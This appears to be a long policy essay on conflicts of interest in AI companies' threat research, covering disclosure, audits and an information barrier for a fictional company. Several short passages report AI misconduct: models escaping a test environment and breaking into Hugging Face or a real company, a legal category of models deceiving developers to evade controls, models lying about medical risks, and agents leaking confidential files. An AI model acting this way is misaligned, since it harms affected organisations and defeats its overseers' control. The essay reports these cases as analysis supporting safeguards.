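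The legislature also dropped provisions that might have made audits more demanding. One 2026 version would have created a state commission to develop standards for AI auditors. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version also covered audits against both existing law and an "advanced safety standard". The final version has neither the commission nor the advanced standard.

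The incentive to shop for a verifier could return even if the law does not change. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI companies they buy from, and insurers to reward good results. Either measure would lead more developers to seek audits, but would also make a favourable report more valuable, as investment rules did for high credit ratings.

### Provisions that would answer the objection

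Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that she had heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Neither law removes that worry, because the developer still chooses the auditor and can still pay it.

Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove part of the pressure. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants companies and governments to contribute to such a fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But if developers still chose their own evaluators from an approved list, lenient evaluators would get more work from the fund. So someone other than the developer also has to choose the evaluator.

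Scholl accepts that random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers, but he argues that it would also destroy the competition that Freedman's plan relies on. Random assignment could preserve competition if the state repeated a sample of each verifier's tests and gave more assignments to the verifiers whose results held up. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate rather than to win the developer's approval. For example, if three verifiers earned weights of 3, 2 and 1, a lottery would give them about 50%, 33% and 17% of the work.

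Such a lottery would work best for measurable abilities, such as whether a model can write a working exploit, and less well for judgements about rare disasters, where a verifier could be wrong for years before anyone knew. For those judgements, the state could assign two verifiers to the same developer and publish both opinions. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators made a related proposal in a September letter, urging companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

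Developers could still hire extra auditors privately and publish only the most favourable report. California could prevent this by listing each covered audit and its scope on the state's register when the audit begins. The public could then see if a report was missing, and the developer would have to explain why. The state could allow redactions on the terms SB 813 sets for verifiers' yearly reports. Under those terms, a verifier must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

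A ban on other sales to audited developers would still be necessary. Even if the state assigned the verifier and a fund paid it, a developer could reward a mild report by buying the verifier's security software a year later. The ban would therefore have to last for some time after the audit. It would also have to cover companies under the same ownership, because a verifier could otherwise sell through a subsidiary, as some Taiwanese clinics did with their pharmacies.

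## Disclosing interests and disclosing findings

Disclosing a conflict of interest tells people about it but does not remove it, as a ban on selling other services to audited companies would. "Disclosure" also refers to the duties to tell a software maker about a flaw and to tell the authorities about an incident. Meeting one of these three duties does little to meet the others. For example, a security company could list its products in every threat report and still tell no one about a dangerous flaw for a year.

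### The coin-jar experiment

The usual argument for disclosing an interest is that readers can then take it into account. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether readers do this.

The researchers assigned each of 147 students to be either an adviser or an estimator. Estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for a closer guess. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read before guessing. The six jars used held $18.16 on average.

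Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. About half of these conflicted advisers worked under a disclosure rule, and a notice in large bold type under their advice told the estimator how they earned their money. Every adviser also made a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was close, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they advised. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

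| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

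After disclosure, conflicted advisers raised their advice by another $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than they did without disclosure, and their errors grew by 30%. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect estimators to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

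The evidence is stronger for advisers than for estimators. The extra discounting could have been due to chance, and the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and discounting it sensibly could make a guess worse.

Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advice averaged about $204,000 from advisers without a conflict, $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those with a disclosed one. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. When a researcher later repeated the house experiment, advisers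 again exaggerated more after disclosure, but there was little evidence that estimators' guesses got worse. Across the two house experiments combined, estimators still earned less with disclosure.

### Why readers discount wrongly

Disclosure helps a reader who corrects for the adviser's bias by roughly the right amount. Suppose an adviser with a hidden conflict adds 3 to a figure and the reader accepts it, for an error of 3. If the adviser adds 7 after disclosing the conflict, the reader's error is smaller than 3 only if the reader subtracts more than 4 and less than 10. Subtracting 2 or 12 leaves an error of 5, more than without disclosure.

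Readers of a threat report may not even know whether to adjust its estimate of the danger up or down. In the experiments, estimators learned from the notice that the adviser wanted a high guess. An AI company, however, can gain from either a high or a low estimate, so disclosing that it sells security products gives readers only half of the information they need.

People also react more to the existence of a payment than to its size. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed economists and members of the American public for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025). Learning of a conflict reduced their trust in an economics paper's findings by 28% on average. According to Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter*, a $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee by only 44%. This reaction may be justified if even small payments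 create loyalty, but the scenarios were hypothetical, so the survey can't show whether the loss of trust matched any real bias. Either way, a company that earns 1% of its revenue from security might lose almost as much trust as one that earns 60%.

Disclosing an interest in person can add pressure to follow the advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more obliged to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could refuse without the adviser knowing. A hospital manager who reads about a vendor's interests alone is therefore better placed to refuse than one who hears about them from the salesman.

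### When disclosure works better

Cain and Banker also review experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when clients could see how earlier advice had turned out and advisers had reputations to protect, when clients could punish bad advice, or when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that an adviser was lying. Advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so anything outside it was a deliberate lie. Real advisers usually have room for honest disagreement and may not notice their own bias.

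Cain was defending his own earlier experiments here. The article declares no conflict of interest, but he had one by the National Academies committee's definition, which counts recognition as an interest. His objection still fits threat research well. A researcher who chooses an alarming test can sincerely believe that it is the most realistic one, and customers would find it hard to prove that it isn't. Researchers get better feedback on individual software flaws than on forecasts of what attackers will do next year, because maintainers eventually confirm or reject the flaws.

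Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could decrease or increase bias, depending on whether advisers thought their profession expected them to put clients or themselves first. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied a market for advice about a coin jar, in which advisers could build reputations. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. AI companies have few competitors who can test the same unreleased model, so competition is a weak substitute for disclosure.

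Disclosure has a clearer benefit when the adviser can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein report three experiments with real money in which disclosure helped when advisers had that option. An evaluator that must state its consulting income from a developer on every report might turn down the consulting work. METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, already has less to disclose. Anthropic or OpenAI could get the same benefit only by giving up a product line.

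### Deadlines for publishing flaws

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher warns a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. This is a compromise between publishing immediately, which would let attackers use the flaw before a repair exists, and never publishing, which would let the maker postpone the repair indefinitely.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known disclosure deadline. It normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, plus 30 days for users to install the fix. The maker gets much less time if attackers are already using the flaw.

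| | Ordinary flaw | Flaw attackers already use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair | 90 days | 7 days |
| Extra time if a repair is nearly ready | 14 days | 3 days |
| Details published if the repair is on time | 30 days after the repair | 30 days after the repair |
| Details published if the repair comes in the extra time | Day 120 | Day 37 |
| Details published if there is no repair or extension | Day 90 | Day 7 |

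The extra time comes out of the 30 days for installation. In an example from Willis (2021), if a maker repairs a flaw on day 100, Google Project Zero publishes on day 120, not day 130. It can also publish earlier if the maker agrees.

Fixed disclosure deadlines limit Project Zero's power to favour Google, which competes with many of the companies whose software the team examines. According to Google Project Zero (2019), a set of answers that has since been updated, the team extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. In one of these, it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in computer processors. The team also credits the policy with making one vendor respond 40% faster.

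In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of making it. The team names the maker, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The announcements are mainly for companies that build on someone else's software. For example, a chipmaker may fix a driver in a month, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone's manufacturer passes on the fix. Big Sleep, Google's project for finding flaws with AI, joined the trial.

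The resulting public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, shows Google's slow repairs to its own products. On 3 November 2026 it contained six unrepaired flaws that had passed their deadlines. Five were in Google's Android or Pixel products, and three of those were about 20 weeks overdue. The list can't show whether the team searches Google's products as hard as it searches Apple's. Of 57 resolved reports from 2026, only 11 had a known date on which the repair first reached a user's device.

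Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* has to cover far more flaws. Under this policy, a human researcher generally confirms each flaw before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic labels the report as AI-generated and includes a possible repair where it can. It tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, unless attackers are already using the flaw. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%.

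A strict deadline could give attackers details of thousands of unrepaired flaws, but a flexible one is harder to check. A few weeks after Anthropic opened its public ledger, VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and argued that the policy contradicted itself about when details would appear. Anthropic now says it publishes a flaw's details once the disclosure window has closed.

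Pacing reports creates a less visible delay, because the deadline can't start until the maintainer receives the report. Suppose Anthropic finds 60 flaws in a project that can handle five a month. It would send the last five after 11 months, and their 90-day deadlines would expire about 14 months after discovery. Someone else with a similar model could easily find them before then. Anthropic could let outsiders see the queue by publishing the number of confirmed flaws waiting to be sent to each project.

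The procedure for disclosing flaws in AI models is less settled than the one for software. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw in a model also affects every company that builds on it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would adapt the software procedure to AI and add a process for settling disputes over what counts as a flaw. Developers can't always repair a model with a small patch, so a disclosure deadline taken from software may be too short.

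### Telling some people first

Staged disclosure gives the people told first an advantage. Financial regulators call this selective disclosure when a company gives material information to favoured investors first. The SEC banned the practice in 2000 with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). A listed company that deliberately gives such information to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must publish it at the same time. If the company does so by accident, it must publish promptly, usually within 24 hours.

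In 2022, AT&T paid $6.25 million to settle SEC charges under this rule. The SEC alleged that AT&T employees had privately phoned analysts at about 20 firms to get them to lower their forecasts before a disappointing sales report.

Regulation FD lets a company share secrets with its lawyers and bankers, or with anyone else who expressly agrees to keep them confidential. Insider-trading law limits what they can do with the information.

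The rule would not normally apply to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. The partners took part as users and software makers rather than investors, and they had confidentiality agreements. The rule's principle of equal treatment fits some parts of the programme better than others. Anthropic could tell everyone at once that its model was unusually good at hacking, but it could not safely publish an unrepaired web browser flaw that way. Releasing the model itself to everyone would have helped attackers as well as defenders.

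The security case for staged access is strongest for organisations whose repairs protect other people. If the Linux Foundation gets a month's head start, anyone who runs Linux can benefit, including competitors of the launch partners. A small first group also limits how many people could steal or misuse the model, and lets the developer find problems before wider release.

The competition case against staged access is strongest when only the partner benefits. JPMorganChase could use the model to secure its own systems months before a smaller bank got access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn which flaws AI finds easily and design products around them before smaller security companies knew. Anthropic chose the partners, so it could have rewarded its largest customers or left out a critic, though there is no evidence that it did either.

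Confidentiality agreements made this advantage larger. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that, according to Anthropic, partners had originally asked for the agreements and the company later loosened them so that findings could spread. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that regulators had privately objected to findings staying in a programme that excluded most financial supervisors.

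The security case also weakens with time. By May 2026 anyone could use GPT-5.5, which had reached a similar level in the AI Security Institute's tests. A smaller bank could then test its own systems with a comparable model, but a criminal could also use one to look for weaknesses in them. Keeping findings from the bank therefore no longer protected it. Developers could limit the unfairness by publishing the criteria for joining, admitting competitors on the same terms and setting an end date in advance.

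Threat researchers could also borrow Regulation FD's treatment of confidential information and let partners use early findings to repair systems but not to sell products or trade shares. A case from 2016 shows the danger of trading on such findings. MedSec, a security company, found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, instead of telling the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares, and MedSec's pay depended partly on that bet. The shares fell by about 5% on the day Muddy Waters published its report. US regulators later confirmed flaws in the devices' home transmitter, but patients had heard about the danger months before a repair was available.

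### Reporting incidents to the authorities

An incident report is a notice to the authorities that something has already gone wrong. California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to file some of these reports.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
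| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | September 2026 |

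SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

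These definitions leave out many incidents that customers would want to know about. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did not cause catastrophic damage, so the definitions would probably cover it only if it counted as deception. They might not cover a model that stole a thousand customers' records without deceiving its developer.

The EU's code of practice defines "without undue delay" more precisely for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must update their report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits this list more easily, because a serious breach counts even if nobody is hurt.

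The Cyber Resilience Act covers security products too. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a defensive tool, its maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours, often before a patch exists. Dozens of security experts objected in 2023 that governments would then hold a list of unpatched flaws that spies could steal or use.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident or concludes that one has happened. Anthropic's models first broke into a real company in April 2026, but Anthropic noticed only in late July. A 15-day deadline would have started only then, so a company that rarely checks its records can comply with the law and still report an incident months after it happened. Requiring regular searches of test records would address this better than a shorter deadline.

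Incident reports may also never reach customers. California exempts them from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality encourages candour and protects sensitive details, but it means a report to the state does not replace telling the people who rely on a product.

### What a threat report should state

A threat report should contain enough detail for readers to check its claims. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, calls on evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. A company that also sells defences should go further. The table shows how such a company might report a test in which its model took over a simulated company network.

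| Question | Too vague | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who sells what? | "We offer security services" | Each product the finding could help or harm, its share of revenue, and whether sales staff saw a draft |
| How many attempts? | "The model took over a network" | Three successes in ten attempts, the cost of each, and whether the network had defenders |
| What is missing? | "Selected results" | A list of every test the company ran, with a reason for each result it left out |
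| Who checked? | "Independently validated" | The checker's name, fee and access, which tests it repeated and how often its results agreed |

The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. That may be enough for a patient attacker, but such a model poses a different danger from one that succeeds every time. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. The AI Security Institute's result for Mythos Preview, three successes in ten, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for the true success rate.

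A company can mislead readers by withholding results, even if every number it publishes is correct. Suppose it runs 20 tests for an ability its model doesn't have, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A company selling a defence could publish only the false alarms, and one seeking approval to release the model could publish only the other results.

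Anthropic's public dashboard shows one way to include failures. *About this dashboard* defines "candidates" as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The dashboard also gives the share of candidates reviewed by outside firms that proved genuine. That share could be too high if the firms review the most promising candidates first, so the report should also explain how they choose which ones to review.

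AAIMES Network recommends that public reports leave out attack methods, dangerous datasets and test questions that future models might learn from, and that governments and other trusted bodies receive more detail. The public version can still describe what is missing and why. A columnist in the Financial Express argues that it should also record any material disagreement between the evaluator and the company.

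The report should also state who could have changed it. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by about half when an organisation that supplied data had the right to review the results. Trust rose by 12% when the organisation had waived that right, according to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*. If an AI company gives up control over an outside report, more people may therefore believe the report when the results are good.

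## An information barrier for an AI company, worked through

An AI company can state in a threat report that its sales staff never saw a draft, but readers have little reason to believe it unless the company has records of who saw what and when. An information barrier would produce those records. As of November 2026, no proposal for a barrier between threat research and sales in an AI company appears to have been published.

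The closest published rules cover outside evaluators' access to AI models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project that Google supported, recommends need-to-know approval, session logs and passwords that expire automatically. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds separation of duties and audit trails. These controls mainly protect the developer's secrets, but a barrier between research and sales has to protect the researchers' judgement from sales pressure.

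Some security companies do the opposite. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Ivory Tower* explains that the company puts researchers inside its product teams because they need to be close to the problems they work on. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, found that the same people or units often handled both attack and defence.

### One finding without a barrier

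Fernhill is an AI company invented, along with its information barrier, for illustration. The company has a general-purpose model, a threat research unit of 30 people and a security product team that sells a scanning service. A researcher finds that an unreleased version of the model can break into file-transfer servers, which companies use to exchange large files with customers. The model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts and finds three previously unknown flaws in two makers' products.

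Without a barrier, she posts the result in a company-wide chat channel. Product engineers start writing a detection rule that afternoon, which is good for customers. A sales manager who hopes to sign a group of hospitals asks whether the rating could be "critical" instead of "high". The rating depends on how many of these servers attackers can reach from the internet. Nobody knows the exact number, so the researcher chooses the more alarming of two reasonable assumptions.

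Sales staff begin hinting to customers that a wave of attacks is coming. Both makers release fixes on day 40, but Fernhill holds its report until day 60, when a new version of its scanner is ready.

Every sentence in the report is true, and nobody ordered anyone to lie, but nothing in the report reveals the sales manager's question or the 20-day wait.

### The same finding with a barrier

With a barrier, the researcher enters the finding in a system that only her unit and a control officer can open. Two colleagues separately rate its severity on a written scale, and the unit locks the agreed rating before anyone else sees the finding. That afternoon the technical detail goes to the two makers and to six named product engineers, who may not share it with sales staff.

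| Information | From and to | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the flaw, affected versions, draft repairs, signs of an attack | Research to the makers and the six engineers | Crosses at once |
| Severity rating, success rate, publication date | Research to product and sales staff | Waits until publication |
| Sales targets, customer pipeline, launch dates | Product and sales staff to research | Never crosses |
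| Technical evidence of attacks on customers | Product to research | Crosses at once, without the customer's name or contract value |

Skilled engineers can guess the severity from the technical detail, so the barrier can't hide it from them, but they can't change the locked rating. If the researchers revise the rating later, they have to record the new evidence, and an auditor can check whether revisions tend to follow contact with the product team.

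A fixed rule sets the publication date, so sales staff have nothing to negotiate. Fernhill publishes the rating and a short warning when the maker releases a repair, and the full details 30 days later. If there is no repair, it publishes after 90 days.

Keeping quiet about a flaw after patching it would be dangerous because the patch can reveal the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) reports that 97.1% of 26,803 flaws had a patch before public disclosure, with a median gap of 18 days. It also presents an AI system that writes exploits from such patches.

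In this version, Fernhill publishes its warning on day 40 and sends customers the detection rule the same day. Sales staff learn of the finding when customers do, and the new scanner still ships on day 60. But Fernhill's engineers have had a 40-day head start over other security companies. Fernhill could share the same detail with competitors who accept the same confidentiality terms, but this would increase the risk of a leak.

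### Approval, records and pay

The control officer approves exceptions to the barrier, as a bank's control room does. She belongs to neither unit and reports to the board's independent directors, who set her pay. A deputy covers nights and holidays. If a product manager needs to know about a finding early, the officer can let him cross the barrier, but he then stays out of related sales work until the finding is published.

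Each log entry records the person or AI agent, the information, the reason, the approver, and when access starts and ends. The log also includes refused requests, because repeated requests from the same sales manager may be a sign of pressure.

Fernhill keeps the log for five years. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Companies that kept logs for the usual 90 days couldn't see how the intruders had got in. Sales pressure on researchers could also take more than a year to come to light.

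Researchers earn a salary, plus a bonus that depends on whether an outside team can reproduce their findings. A committee with no product or sales managers sets both. Severity ratings don't affect the bonus, so a researcher gains nothing directly from a more alarming finding.

Shares in the company are harder to deal with. Suppose a researcher owns $1 million of Fernhill shares and the security business makes up 5% of the company's value. If an alarming report raises the value of that business by 10%, she gains $5,000. If the report instead delays the main model and cuts the whole company's value by 5%, she loses $50,000. Her shares therefore give her a stronger reason to understate a threat than to overstate it. Fernhill could pay researchers in cash instead, but it might struggle to hire them.

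### How an auditor would test the log

Suppose the log contains 400 crossings in a year and an outside auditor picks 60 at random. For each one, she checks the approval and the reason, whether access ended on time, and what the recipient did over the next month. If 20 of the 400 were improper, the chance that her sample misses all of them is

C(380, 60) / C(400, 60) ≈ 3.6%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. She would therefore find at least one about 96% of the time. If only four were improper, she would find one just 48% of the time. It makes sense for her to check every emergency, every changed rating and every crossing by an executive, and sample only the rest.

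The auditor can't find unlogged conversations by sampling the log. To look for them, the auditor can start with sales presentations, customer emails and launch plans, and ask how the staff involved got their information. If a presentation from day 30 includes a warning about file-transfer servers, the person who wrote it should be able to point to a public source.

The auditor can also compare Fernhill's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. If Fernhill overrates only the flaws that its scanner detects, commercial bias is a likely explanation. If it overrates all flaws equally, the problem may be its rating method.

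### What separation would cost

A barrier would do the most harm if it slowed repairs. How much a short delay matters depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw, and the published figures differ widely. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days, while *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives zero, using data from the Zero Day Clock project. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports a figure between the two, from the security company Rapid7.

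| Source | What it measures | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 days (2025) |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Median time from publication to listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws | 5 days (2025) | 8.5 days |
| *Certifying Ghosts* | Median time from disclosure to first trusted exploit | 0 days (2025–26) | 771 days (2018) |
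| Kutscher | Estimated mean time to exploit | 7 days before the patch (2025) | Not given |

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, show why such figures are fragile. They studied 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For nearly two thirds, the earliest date for that evidence was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which could be years after the first attack. They could establish in 59 cases that evidence of a patch came after evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. None of the records showed when anyone had told the software's maker about the flaw, so these data can't be used to estimate how much an internal delay would slow repairs.

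If someone else discovers half of all such flaws within a year, at a constant rate, the chance that they find a particular flaw is roughly 0.6% during a three-day delay and 5.5% during a 30-day delay. Most flaws are never attacked. Garrity found confirmed exploitation of only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI. But Fernhill can't know in advance which ones attackers will use, so the technical detail should cross the barrier within hours.

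*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares companies in Project Glasswing, which had early access to Mythos Preview, with Chinese technology companies that couldn't use it. The Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese ones, and repaired them as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

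That fall does not show that any attacks were prevented, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. Anthropic also chose the participants, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

The study also suggests that outside researchers may not make up for a company's delay in reporting flaws. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. If outside researchers also stop searching software that Fernhill's model covers, they are less likely to find a flaw that Fernhill is slow to report.

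Separation can also keep researchers and engineers from sharing unwritten knowledge. Security teams often share it in "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together. In PlexTrac's *Survey Says Improve Your Security Posture by Purple Teaming*, 88% of those who used such exercises called them very effective, compared with 52% of those who used separate attack and defence teams. This is weak evidence, since respondents judged their own exercises in a vendor's survey. Security Risk Advisors (2026) drew on more than 160 joint exercises, but results from joint exercises alone can't show whether separate teams would have done worse.

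Joint exercises can't replace every separate test. Rapid7 points out that in a true red-team test the defenders don't know about the attack, so the test can show whether they would notice a real one. Fernhill can use both methods. Its researchers may hold joint exercises with product engineers after locking a rating, as long as no sales staff attend and the log records who took part.

The barrier also needs staff. A control officer, a deputy and an engineer to maintain separate systems would add three people to a unit of 30, and the company would also have to pay the auditor. The six product engineers may have to repeat some of the researchers' work. Charnock and colleagues warn that AI companies may have few people experienced in running such safeguards, and that those people may not have time.

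### AI agents that can read both sides

Even a strict barrier between people can fail if both units use an AI agent that can read everyone's files. A sales manager might ask the agent to draft an email to a hospital, and the agent might mention file-transfer servers because it had read about the finding an hour earlier.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated office tasks that required an agent to pass on some of the information it found and withhold the rest. Depending on the model, the agents revealed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The model that leaked least conveyed only 53% of the information it was supposed to pass on, and agents that conveyed more also tended to leak more. No model tested was newer than GPT-5, so current models may do better, but making a model larger did not reliably solve the problem.

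An agent may also break the rules by combining information from files it is allowed to open. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a document suitable for a business partner and a confidential one, then sends the partner a summary of both. Each read looks harmless, so a check on individual files would miss the problem.

An ordinary log wouldn't show it either. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) imagines one agent that is allowed to read confidential deal files and another that is allowed to message a trading desk. A log of their actions can't show whether the message drew on the files unless it also records which side of the barrier each source and recipient is on, and what each message was based on. Fernhill's log would have to link the sales manager's email to every file that contributed to it.

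Janssen considers such records necessary but not sufficient. Even a detailed log can miss information that a person copies from one screen to another, or that an agent repeats from a summary that no longer shows its source. Janssen has planned an experiment but has not reported results.

Giving each unit its own agents is safer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a personal assistant that served several people and could leak information between them through its shared memory. The remedy was to replace it with four agents that share no files and communicate through a single channel, where software checks each message. Some of those checks rely on a language model, which can make mistakes.

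*Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that limits in code can be stronger than a bank's Chinese wall, because an agent that can't open a file can't consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives. But this is true only if the limits are secure. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from their test environment, so Fernhill can't assume that its limits will stop a model that is good at hacking.

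Fernhill also keeps sales goals out of its research agents' instructions. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight models in situations where commercial goals conflicted with users' safety, and found that models lied about medical risks and dismissed safety concerns. The experiment concerned advice to customers, but an agent that helps to rate threats could also slant its ratings if it were given sales goals. Fernhill doesn't train a shared model on both units' files either, because its log couldn't trace what the model had learned from each.

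### Other hard cases

A ten-person start-up can't run this barrier, because the person who finds a flaw may also have to sell the product. It can still lock its ratings, follow a fixed publication rule and pay an outsider to check the findings that matter most to sales. It can also disclose its interests in detail. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), three authors who work for Irregular state which recommendations match the company's services and could expand its market.

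Fernhill's chief executive oversees both units and may have to stop a release, so she needs to hear about a dangerous ability at once. The log records what she learns. She can't change the rating or the publication date, and the independent directors decide on any related product launch until the finding is public. The barrier can't stop her from hinting at the result she wants. Researchers can report such hints to the directors, but reporting will help only if the directors are willing to overrule her.

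Staff who move across the barrier take their knowledge with them. A researcher who joins the product team loses access to research files that day and can't work on related products until the findings she knows about are public. A salesman who joins the research unit may know which customers are close to signing, so for a year he can't rate findings that affect the products he used to sell. In a unit of 30, several such moves could leave too few people to rate a finding.

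An active attack justifies suspending part of the barrier. Suppose Fernhill learns on day 12 that criminals are using one of the three flaws. Even a short wait for approval could be harmful. Kutscher reports that the median time between a first break-in and its handover to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Any researcher or product engineer can therefore suspend the barrier for that flaw immediately, but must tell the control officer within an hour. Fernhill then warns the public and gives the technical detail to everyone who can help customers defend themselves, including competing security companies. The suspension ends after 72 hours unless the independent directors renew it. Researchers still don't receive sales targets or customer pipelines, because nobody needs that information to stop an attack.

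Staff could misuse this exception by treating an ordinary finding as an emergency. The auditor checks whether each suspension began with evidence of a real attack and whether anyone used the information to make a sale.

### Moving threat assessment outside the company

Fernhill could instead reduce the conflict of interest by having a public body or a separate non-profit assess the threat from its models. A public body can also compare competing companies' models. Mosk cites a US government test of exploit-writing in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1.

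But outside bodies have limited capacity and access. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that the institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A body with so little time could miss an ability that Fernhill's own researchers would find in months of daily work.

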